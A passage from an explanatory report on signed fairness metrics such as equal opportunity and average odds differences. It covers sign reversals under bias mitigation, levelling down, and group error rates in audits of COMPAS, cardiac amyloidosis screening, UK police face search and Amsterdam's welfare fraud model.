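| 0.020 | −11.9 | −3.0 ± 5.0 | −12.2 | +3.3 ± 5.1 |
| 0.015 | −9.2 | +2.7 ± 5.1 | −9.6 | +9.8 ± 4.5 |
| 0.010 | −6.3 | +8.1 ± 3.2 | −7.3 | +14.3 ± 2.9 |
| 0.005 | −0.3 | +19.9 ± 6.2 | −2.9 | +22.5 ± 2.6 |

For logistic regression, the approval gap and EOD are almost perfectly correlated. Each point taken off the approval gap raises EOD by about 1.9 points. But EOD reaches zero while the approval gap is still about 10 points. When the approval gap has almost closed, high-income men are 20 points less likely than high-income women to get a favourable prediction.

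The attack on the test data did not cause the reversal. Without it, EOD for logistic regression still moved from −9.7 to +17.9 between the loosest and tightest limits. Rivas and Frank did not apply the same limits to ordinary training, so it is unknown whether adversarial training changes the point at which the sign reverses.

They also give an exact condition for a reversal. With the signs used here, it follows from

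new EOD = old EOD + (change in women's TPR − change in men's TPR)

If EOD is negative before mitigation, it becomes positive exactly when women's TPR rises relative to men's by more than the size of the original gap. This follows from the definition of EOD and doesn't predict how a training method will change the two rates. An auditor can check the condition by comparing both groups' TPRs before and after mitigation.

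Under the strongest attack, the three logistic regressions had EODs of −14.2, −21.1 and −12.9 without a limit. The 0.015 limit raised them by about 21, 18 and 18 points. The first and third became positive, at +6.5 and +4.8, but the second started further below zero and stayed negative, at −3.1. Across both models, all four attack strengths and all three seeds, the sign reversed somewhere between the loosest and tightest limits in 18 of 24 cases. When the average EOD is near zero, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so an average close to zero doesn't mean that a typical model satisfies equal opportunity.

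### Which group's rates moved

The approval gap shrank mostly because men received fewer favourable predictions. The next table compares the models with no limit and with the 0.015 limit, on data without an attack. Rivas and Frank report each group's TPR and balanced accuracy, which give the FPR as TPR + 1 − 2 × balanced accuracy.

| | Logistic regression, no limit | Logistic regression, limit | Neural network, no limit | Neural network, limit |
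|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men predicted favourable | 24.9% | 16.5% | 26.7% | 20.3% |
| Women predicted favourable | 6.4% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% |
| TPR, men | 57.6% | 41.8% | 63.5% | 52.3% |
| TPR, women | 40.2% | 44.8% | 54.7% | 61.0% |
| FPR, men | 9.9% | 4.9% | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| FPR, women | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| EOD (points) | −17.3 | +3.0 | −8.7 | +8.7 |
| FPR gap (points) | −7.9 | −2.4 | −7.5 | −2.0 |
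| AOD (points) | −12.6 | +0.3 | −8.1 | +3.4 |

The loss of favourable predictions among men accounts for about 90% of the narrowing of the gap with logistic regression and 78% with the neural network. With logistic regression, roughly three-fifths of the favourable predictions men lost had been correct. The rest had been wrong, because those men did not have high incomes.

With the limit, AOD for logistic regression is almost zero because two differences cancel out. Women with high incomes get favourable predictions more often than men with high incomes, while men without high incomes still get undeserved favourable predictions more often than women without high incomes. The near-zero AOD therefore doesn't mean that the models satisfy equalized odds. Under the strongest attack, AOD and EOD for the same models have opposite signs, at −0.3 and +2.7.

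### What an absolute value would have shown

An absolute value would hide the neural network's change from −8.7 to +8.7. For logistic regression, the absolute values of the average EODs in the first table are 16.1, 9.8, 3.0, 2.7, 8.1 and 19.9 as the limit tightens. An auditor could tell from these values that a moderate limit gives the smallest gap and that the tightest limit gives a large one, but not that the 9.8 is a disadvantage for women and the 8.1 a disadvantage for men. Someone who responded to the 8.1 by tightening the limit further would widen the gap.

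The result also depends on whether the analyst takes absolute values before or after averaging. At the 0.015 limit, the three runs under attack average +2.7, but their absolute values average 4.8, because one run has the opposite sign from the other two.

### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-off group gains, the better-off group loses, or both. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call it "levelling down" when equality comes from making the better-off group, or every group, worse off. They are mainly concerned with losses that don't help the worse-off group.

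Their example is a screening system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A "high risk" prediction is favourable here because it leads to follow-up care. Developers can first relabel as high risk some Black patients whose predictions are uncertain, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains when further relabelling would create too many false alarms, they can close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk. More white patients will then go without follow-up care, and no Black patient will benefit.

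Equal opportunity requires equal TPRs but doesn't set how high they should be. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies this criterion, so they have an incentive to equalize TPRs in the way that loses the least accuracy. Changing the model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. The most accurate way to reach equality is therefore often to raise the worse-off group's TPR and lower the other's. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-off group's TPR would mean changing more certain predictions, which usually reduces accuracy more.

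Mittelstadt and colleagues tested bias mitigation on introductory examples from two toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360. With Fairlearn, they trained models on the census income data using a method called exponentiated gradient, and applied three constraints in turn: equal approval rates, equal TPRs and equal true negative rates. They let the decision trees grow deeper than in the original example so that the models could treat the groups differently. Each constraint narrowed the gap by raising the disadvantaged group's rate and lowering the advantaged group's. The rate that fell was men's under the first two constraints and women's under the third. AIF360's reweighing narrowed the gap in the same way on the German credit data, raising women's rate and lowering men's. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of image classifiers by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed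 the TPR gap by lowering the average TPR of every group.

They argue that levelling down harms people for no good reason where a correct prediction is valuable in itself, as in medicine. They also argue that it shows a lack of equal concern for those affected and fails the aim of equality law, which is to improve the position of disadvantaged groups. They accept equality metrics as a warning that a system may be treating groups differently, but object to using them to decide which model to deploy.

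The argument is weaker where favourable outcomes are scarce. An employer with ten vacancies can't hire more people from one group without hiring fewer from another, so one group's loss makes the other's gain possible. The income experiment didn't fix the number of favourable predictions. Under the limit, the neural network made fewer of them overall, and its TPR for men fell to 52.3%, below the 54.7% that women had before the limit.

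Neither EOD nor AOD can reveal levelling down, because both measure the differences between groups' rates, not how high those rates are. Suppose a bank starts with the rates in the first column and considers three ways to mitigate the bias.

| | Original | Unprivileged group raised | Privileged group lowered | Both groups lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, privileged group | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
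| TPR, unprivileged group | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| FPR, privileged group | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| FPR, unprivileged group | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| EOD | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AOD | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three repairs score perfectly on both metrics, but the first greatly helps the unprivileged group's reliable borrowers, the second doesn't affect them, and the third harms them. The signed metrics don't distinguish the repairs any better than the unsigned ones do. Mittelstadt and colleagues make the same criticism of fairness reports that combine two group rates into a single difference.

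They propose replacing equality with minimum rates, for example a TPR of at least 85% in every group. In the table, this would rule out the second and third repairs. A minimum TPR alone isn't enough, because a bank could meet it by approving everyone, including all the defaulters. The bank would also need a limit on FPRs or its losses.

### The cost in accuracy

The limits in the income experiment reduced accuracy as well as the approval gap. Under the strongest attack, the logistic regression's balanced accuracy was 71.9% with no limit, 67.3% with a limit of 0.015 and 59.0% with a limit of 0.005. The neural network's fell less, from 74.2% to 71.1% and 67.0%. These results don't show whether another method could have achieved the same parity with less loss of accuracy. Hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on the 2016 repair.

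In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested that claim by training 11,000 models on six datasets. Five came from a US census survey and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. The main experiments compared four racial groups. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German credit, two of the three datasets in the AIF360 evaluation, because of known problems with the data.

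Cruz and Hardt identify two errors in earlier comparisons. First, researchers often required exact equality from the 2016 repair but only approximate equality from other methods, which is easier to achieve without losing accuracy. Second, researchers often compared methods built on different underlying models, so a new method could look better only because its underlying model produced better scores.

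To correct the second error, they chose the most accurate threshold for each group in each model, ignoring fairness. They call this "unprocessing" because it undoes the effect of a fairness constraint on the thresholds, which shows how good the underlying scores are. They then selected the model that was most accurate after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds again, allowing error-rate gaps of 0, 1, 2 and more percentage points. This also corrected the first error, since they could compare methods at the same size of gap.

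On every dataset, changing the thresholds of the best model matched or beat every other method's accuracy, within the margin of error, at each level of equality, such as a 5-point gap. Training methods designed for fairness were still useful on three of the five census datasets, where one of them produced the best underlying scores.

The result seems to conflict with the AIF360 evaluation, in which equalized-odds repairs changed little. This may be partly because AIF360's version of the 2016 repair randomly changes yes-or-no predictions, while Cruz and Hardt adjusted thresholds on scores. Their conclusion covers data in tables, not images or text, and their method can only be used when each person's group is known at the time of the decision.

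Cruz and Hardt measure unfairness as the largest absolute gap in TPR or FPR between any two groups. This works for comparing how much accuracy each method loses, but it doesn't show which groups gained or whether any gap changed direction.

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) proposes a post-processing method that does not need to know the person's group. It runs the classifier once with each value of the protected attribute and averages the two scores. Across nine combinations of dataset and model, the method reduced AOD by up to 45% while accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. The paper defines its demographic parity and equalized odds differences as absolute values, so they have no sign. A percentage reduction in AOD does not show the sign either, since a change from −0.20 to −0.11 and a change from −0.20 to +0.11 are both reductions of 45% in size.

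The paper also states that, after averaging, the equalized odds difference can't exceed half the average amount the classifier's score changes when the protected attribute is switched. This can't be right in general. If a classifier ignores sex, its score stays the same when sex is switched, so the bound would be zero. But the models in the income experiment ignored sex and still had TPR gaps of up to 17 points, because other features, such as occupation and marital status, differ between men and women.

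Recent work has moved on to tabular foundation models, which train on very large numbers of tables and can then make predictions about a new table from a few labelled examples, without further training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* presents FairTFM, which learns during its initial training to hide information about a protected attribute from the part that makes predictions. The researchers tested it on 120 tasks from US census data that varied in outcome, state and protected attribute (sex, age or race).

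| Average over 120 tasks | Accuracy | Absolute TPR gap | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, a foundation model without mitigation | 77.0% | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| XGBoost, a standard method using decision trees | 74.4% | 0.097 | 0.144 |
| FairPFN, an earlier foundation model trained for fairness | 69.0% | 0.069 | 0.078 |
| FairTFM, weakest fairness setting reported | 72.9% | 0.065 | 0.098 |
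| FairTFM, strongest fairness setting reported | 68.8% | 0.025 | 0.072 |

The most accurate model had gaps about as large as XGBoost's, so higher accuracy did not come with more equal error rates. Compared with TabPFNv2.5, FairTFM's strongest setting cut the TPR gap by about three-quarters but lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points. In a test on Alabama income data with age as the protected attribute, models trained with exponentiated gradient achieved better combinations of accuracy and equal error rates than FairTFM.

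All of these gaps are absolute values. If FairTFM changed a gap from −0.10 to +0.03 in one task and to −0.03 in another, both would count as the same improvement. The averages also leave out the groups' TPRs, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from levelling down.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined eight mitigation methods on tabular data, looking at the effects on each group as well as the gap between them. It found a zero-sum pattern, in which gains for one group came with losses for another. This agrees with the toolkit examples from Mittelstadt and colleagues but differs from earlier studies of images and language.

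Trade-offs may be easier to avoid with images. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods on seven datasets and found that a carefully tuned ordinary model could match or beat methods designed for fairness. Random changes to the training images, a common technique not designed to reduce bias, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets. These results describe overall improvement and don't include a signed gap, so they don't show which group benefited.

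## What the metrics show about systems in use

The experiments on bias mitigation mostly used classifiers that researchers had trained on public datasets. Auditors have also published error rates by group for some of the systems that courts, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use. Few of these audits report a signed EOD or AOD, but readers can calculate both from the published rates.

### COMPAS

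US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score from the company Northpointe, to predict reoffending. The main evidence on its errors comes from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 article by the American news organisation ProPublica. The analysis covers people scored before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. COMPAS rates each person from 1 to 10 and calls scores of 1 to 4 low risk. ProPublica treated everyone above 4 as "higher risk" and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It had two years of records for 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

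| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, it wrongly rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

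Bellamy and colleagues make "did not recidivate" the favourable label for the COMPAS data, whereas most writers on COMPAS treat "will reoffend" as the positive label. The next table shows the metrics under each labelling, with Black defendants as the unprivileged group.

| | Positive label: did not reoffend | Positive label: will reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, Black defendants | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| TPR, white defendants | 76.5% | 52.3% |
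| FPR, Black defendants | 28.0% | 44.8% |
| FPR, white defendants | 47.7% | 23.5% |
| EOD (points) | −21.4 | +19.7 |
| FPR gap (points) | −19.7 | +21.4 |
| AOD (points) | −20.6 | +20.6 |

Both columns show a disadvantage for Black defendants. In the first, a positive prediction is a favourable low-risk rating, and the negative values mean that Black defendants get it less often. In the second, a positive prediction is a higher-risk rating, and the positive values mean that Black defendants get it more often. Because the labels are swapped, each column's EOD equals the other's FPR gap with the sign reversed. Someone who applied AIF360's reading rule to the second column without reversing it would conclude that COMPAS favours Black defendants.

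Sampling error can't explain the result. With "did not reoffend" as the positive label, the 95% interval for EOD runs from about −25 to −18 points. The result also holds at a higher cutoff. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

The two gaps have the same sign, so Black defendants were less likely to be rated low-risk whether or not they went on to reoffend. COMPAS separated people who reoffended from those who didn't about equally well in each group, with a balanced accuracy of 63.6% for Black defendants and 64.4% for white defendants.

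Northpointe replied that error rates were the wrong test. As Fogliato and colleagues recount, the company's researchers showed that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity and ranked people by risk about equally well in both groups. ProPublica's own counts largely support this. Among people rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Among those rated low risk, 65% of Black defendants and 71% of white defendants did not reoffend, a slightly wider gap. Overall, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ this much, an imperfect score can't exactly equalise both the error rates and the predictive values.

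Predictive parity is a weaker defence of COMPAS when the groups are men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with a high-risk score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with a high-risk score. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but has little effect on the error rates, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. It does change the predictive values. If the surplus reoffenders were spread evenly over both groups and all scores, the share of people rated higher-risk who reoffended would fall from 63% and 59% in the two groups to about 54% and 50%.

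### Screening for a heart disease

In cardiac amyloidosis, abnormal protein builds up in the heart. Doctors often miss it for years, and in the United States they miss it more often in Black patients. Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, tested algorithms that flag patients who may have the most relevant form. They used records of 3,368 heart-failure patients from one Chicago-area health system, 176 of whom had a confirmed diagnosis. The confirmed cases included 59 Black patients and 103 white patients, and the other patients included 243 Black patients and 2,563 white patients.

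The paper reports fairness as ratios, but it also gives each group's sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity. The signed values below follow from those rates, with "flagged" as the positive label and Black patients as the unprivileged group. The Mayo score is a simple points system, and the other two models analyze ultrasound videos of the heart.

| | Mayo score | EchoNet-LVH | EchoGo Amyloidosis |
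|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, Black patients | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| TPR, white patients | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| FPR, Black patients | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| FPR, white patients | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| EOD | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| FPR gap | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| AOD | +0.020 | +0.005 | +0.075 |

EchoNet-LVH did worse for Black patients on both error rates. It missed a slightly larger share of those who had the disease and raised false alarms for a larger share of those who did not. The TPR and FPR gaps have opposite signs, so they nearly cancel in the AOD, which is just above zero. The EOD is very uncertain, with an interval from about −0.18 to +0.14, because only 59 Black patients had the disease. The FPR gap is probably real, at roughly +0.01 to +0.05, though it is small and the published rates are rounded.

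EchoGo, which US regulators cleared for sale in November 2024, has a positive EOD and a positive FPR gap. Its AOD of +0.075 would usually be read as a higher benefit for Black patients, but two-thirds of that figure comes from false alarms. The data establish only the FPR gap, whose interval runs from +0.05 to +0.15. The interval for EOD runs from −0.06 to +0.16, which includes zero. A false alarm here leads to more tests, which is much less harmful than a missed diagnosis but hardly a benefit.

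Hourmozdi and colleagues gave most weight to missed diagnoses and concluded that the models carry a low risk of harm from racial bias. Three of them work for Ultromics, which makes EchoGo. Their priority is reasonable for this disease, but none of their three fairness metrics compares false positive rates, so their summary leaves out the clearest difference between the groups. The base rates help explain this difference. About 20% of the Black patients in the study had the disease, compared with 4% of the white patients. As in the COMPAS data, the group with the higher base rate also had the higher false positive rate. A flagged Black patient was still much more likely to have the disease than a flagged white patient (roughly 54% versus 29%).

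### Face searches by police

British police can search the custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face that matches a picture of an unknown person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software they use. The test searched for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, in a database of about 180,000 photographs. The TPR is the share of searches for people in the database that found the right person, and the FPR is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned anyone.

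The software returns a match only if its similarity score passes a threshold, and the laboratory published each group's rates at five thresholds. The following gaps are the rates for Black people minus those for white people, in percentage points.

| Threshold | EOD | FPR gap | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −4.4 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| 0.85 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| 0.80 | +0.5 | +5.5 | +3.0 |
| 0.75 | +0.4 | +21.3 | +10.9 |
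| 0.70 | +0.1 | +39.4 | +19.8 |

With the same software and the same faces, the AOD is negative at the strictest setting and large and positive at the loosest. The laboratory tested the difference in TPR between Black and white people at the 0.90 threshold and the difference in FPR at the 0.80 threshold, and both were statistically significant. The small EODs at the lower thresholds could easily be due to chance.

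The reading rule fails badly here because +19.8, the value at a threshold of 0.70, would count as a large benefit for Black people. The figure mostly reflects a difference in false matches. When the person was not in the database, 51.0% of searches for a Black person still returned someone, compared with 11.6% of searches for a white person. A false match does not harm the person in the searched picture, but it can make a suspect of someone else, usually a person of the same ethnicity, sex and age group whose photograph is on file. EOD and AOD assign each error to the person the prediction is about, so they don't properly record this kind of harm.

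Age gives a clearer case of opposite signs. At a threshold of 0.80, the software found 97.9% of people aged 12 to 20 and 99.3% of those over 40. Its false positive rates were 3.3% for the younger group and 0.1% for the older group. With the younger group as the unprivileged group, EOD is −1.4 points, the FPR gap is +3.2 and AOD is +0.9. The software made both kinds of error more often for young people, although only the difference in false positives is statistically significant.

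The choice of setting has been contentious. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

A second test had too small a sample to establish much about rare errors. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) examined software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. At one threshold that police have used, the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only three volunteers triggered a false alert, even with a watchlist of 180,000 people, so the sign of the FPR gap is unknown. The laboratory classed the software as equitable at this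 threshold for smaller watchlists because no difference was significant. With only 51 Black men and 86 white men in the sample, the lack of significance doesn't rule out a real gap of several points.

### Welfare investigations in Amsterdam

Amsterdam built a model to choose which welfare applications staff should investigate. The city gave journalists the code and error counts by group, and they published their analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model's 15 inputs did not include nationality. Even so, among applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, the first version flagged 43.9% of those who were not Dutch and 25.9% of those who were.

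The article's percentages imply that the model caught about 59% of the non-Dutch applications that warranted an investigation and 44% of the Dutch ones, though the article doesn't state these figures. If "not flagged" is the favourable prediction and non-Dutch applicants are the unprivileged group, EOD is −18.0 points, the FPR gap is −14.8 and AOD is −16.4. As with COMPAS, both gaps have the same sign, but comparing predictive values reverses which group is worse off. Flags were wrong for 33% of flagged non-Dutch applicants and 40% of flagged Dutch applicants.

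The city then reweighted the training data, which removed most of the difference in tests. It piloted the new version on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. During the pilot, Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The city shelved the project that November.

The city's measure divided the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including those who did warrant an investigation, so it was not an error rate. For the first version, non-Dutch applicants fared 1.3 times as badly by this measure and 1.7 times as badly by the rate of false flags among people who had done nothing wrong. The reversal in the city's measure resembles the sign reversals in the mitigation experiments, but it doesn't prove that EOD changed sign.

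### Content moderation, language models and hiring

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial services that detect hate speech. They grouped the texts by the people they were about, not by who wrote them. In one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people (96%), although only half were hateful. It flagged about 52% of a larger selection from the whole dataset, which was also half hateful. Because half the texts in each set were hateful, AOD equals the difference between these percentages, or about +44 points with "flagged" as the positive label.

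Both underlying gaps are also positive. If the service had caught every hateful text about Jewish people, it would still have flagged 185 of the 200 harmless ones. If it had flagged every harmless text, it would still have caught 185 of the 200 hateful ones. EOD is therefore at least +28 points, and the FPR gap is at least +53. Under this setting, the service protects Jewish people well as targets of abuse but flags almost everything written by people who want to discuss Jewish life, and a single sign can't describe both effects.

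Studies of large language models as classifiers often don't report which group a gap favors. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tests such models on yes-or-no predictions from tables of personal data, and defines every gap between white and Black people as an absolute value.

In hiring, the software may make an audit harder. Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, used data on job applicants and employees to test eight tools that build prediction models automatically. Very few had dashboards that showed fairness metrics for particular groups, and most relied on users without technical training to notice problems.

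### Causes, missing outcomes and hidden subgroups

An audit of error rates doesn't show what caused a gap. ProPublica tried to narrow down the cause with a regression. Among defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history, type of charge and later record of reoffending, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score. That rules out some simple explanations, but the regression could adjust only for what the records contained. In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports had the code and the error counts but could not say why the bias changed direction.

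Comparing two versions of a model can help show what contributes to a gap between groups. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* compared two versions of UTICalc, a calculator that estimates a child's risk of a urinary tract infection. The version without race as an input had a smaller gap in true positive rates between Black children and other children. This is good evidence that using race contributed to the original gap, provided the versions did not differ in other important ways.

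Audits also leave out people for whom there is no prediction or no reliable outcome. Hourmozdi and colleagues started with 4,800 patients and dropped 1,432 because at least one of the ultrasound models gave no usable result. A hospital can't drop such patients, and if the models fail more often on one group's scans, the published EOD won't reflect that. The comparison patients may also include undiagnosed cases, because most heart-failure patients never have a definitive test for amyloidosis, and doctors overlook the disease more often in Black patients. If some of the roughly 44 Black patients whom EchoGo seemed to flag wrongly did have the disease, the model correctly flagged cases that doctors had missed, and its FPR gap is smaller than +0.10.

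An average for a group can also hide large differences within it. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police database software, the false positive rate for Black people at a threshold of 0.80 was 5.5%. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so an auditor who compared only ethnic groups would have overstated the problem for the men and understated it for the women. Dividing people by both ethnicity and sex solves this problem, but an auditor won't always think of the relevant subgroups.

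*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) searched for such subgroups in a commercial score that health systems had used, with synthetic data modelled on 48,784 yearly patient records. The researchers converted the score into a predicted number of illnesses, which averaged 1.35 against an actual 1.36. But the predictions were wrong in all five subgroups that their method identified from patients' medical features. One subgroup consisted largely of people with high blood pressure, and the score underestimated illnesses for both its Black and white patients. It contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the white patients', so the underestimation affected Black patients more often.
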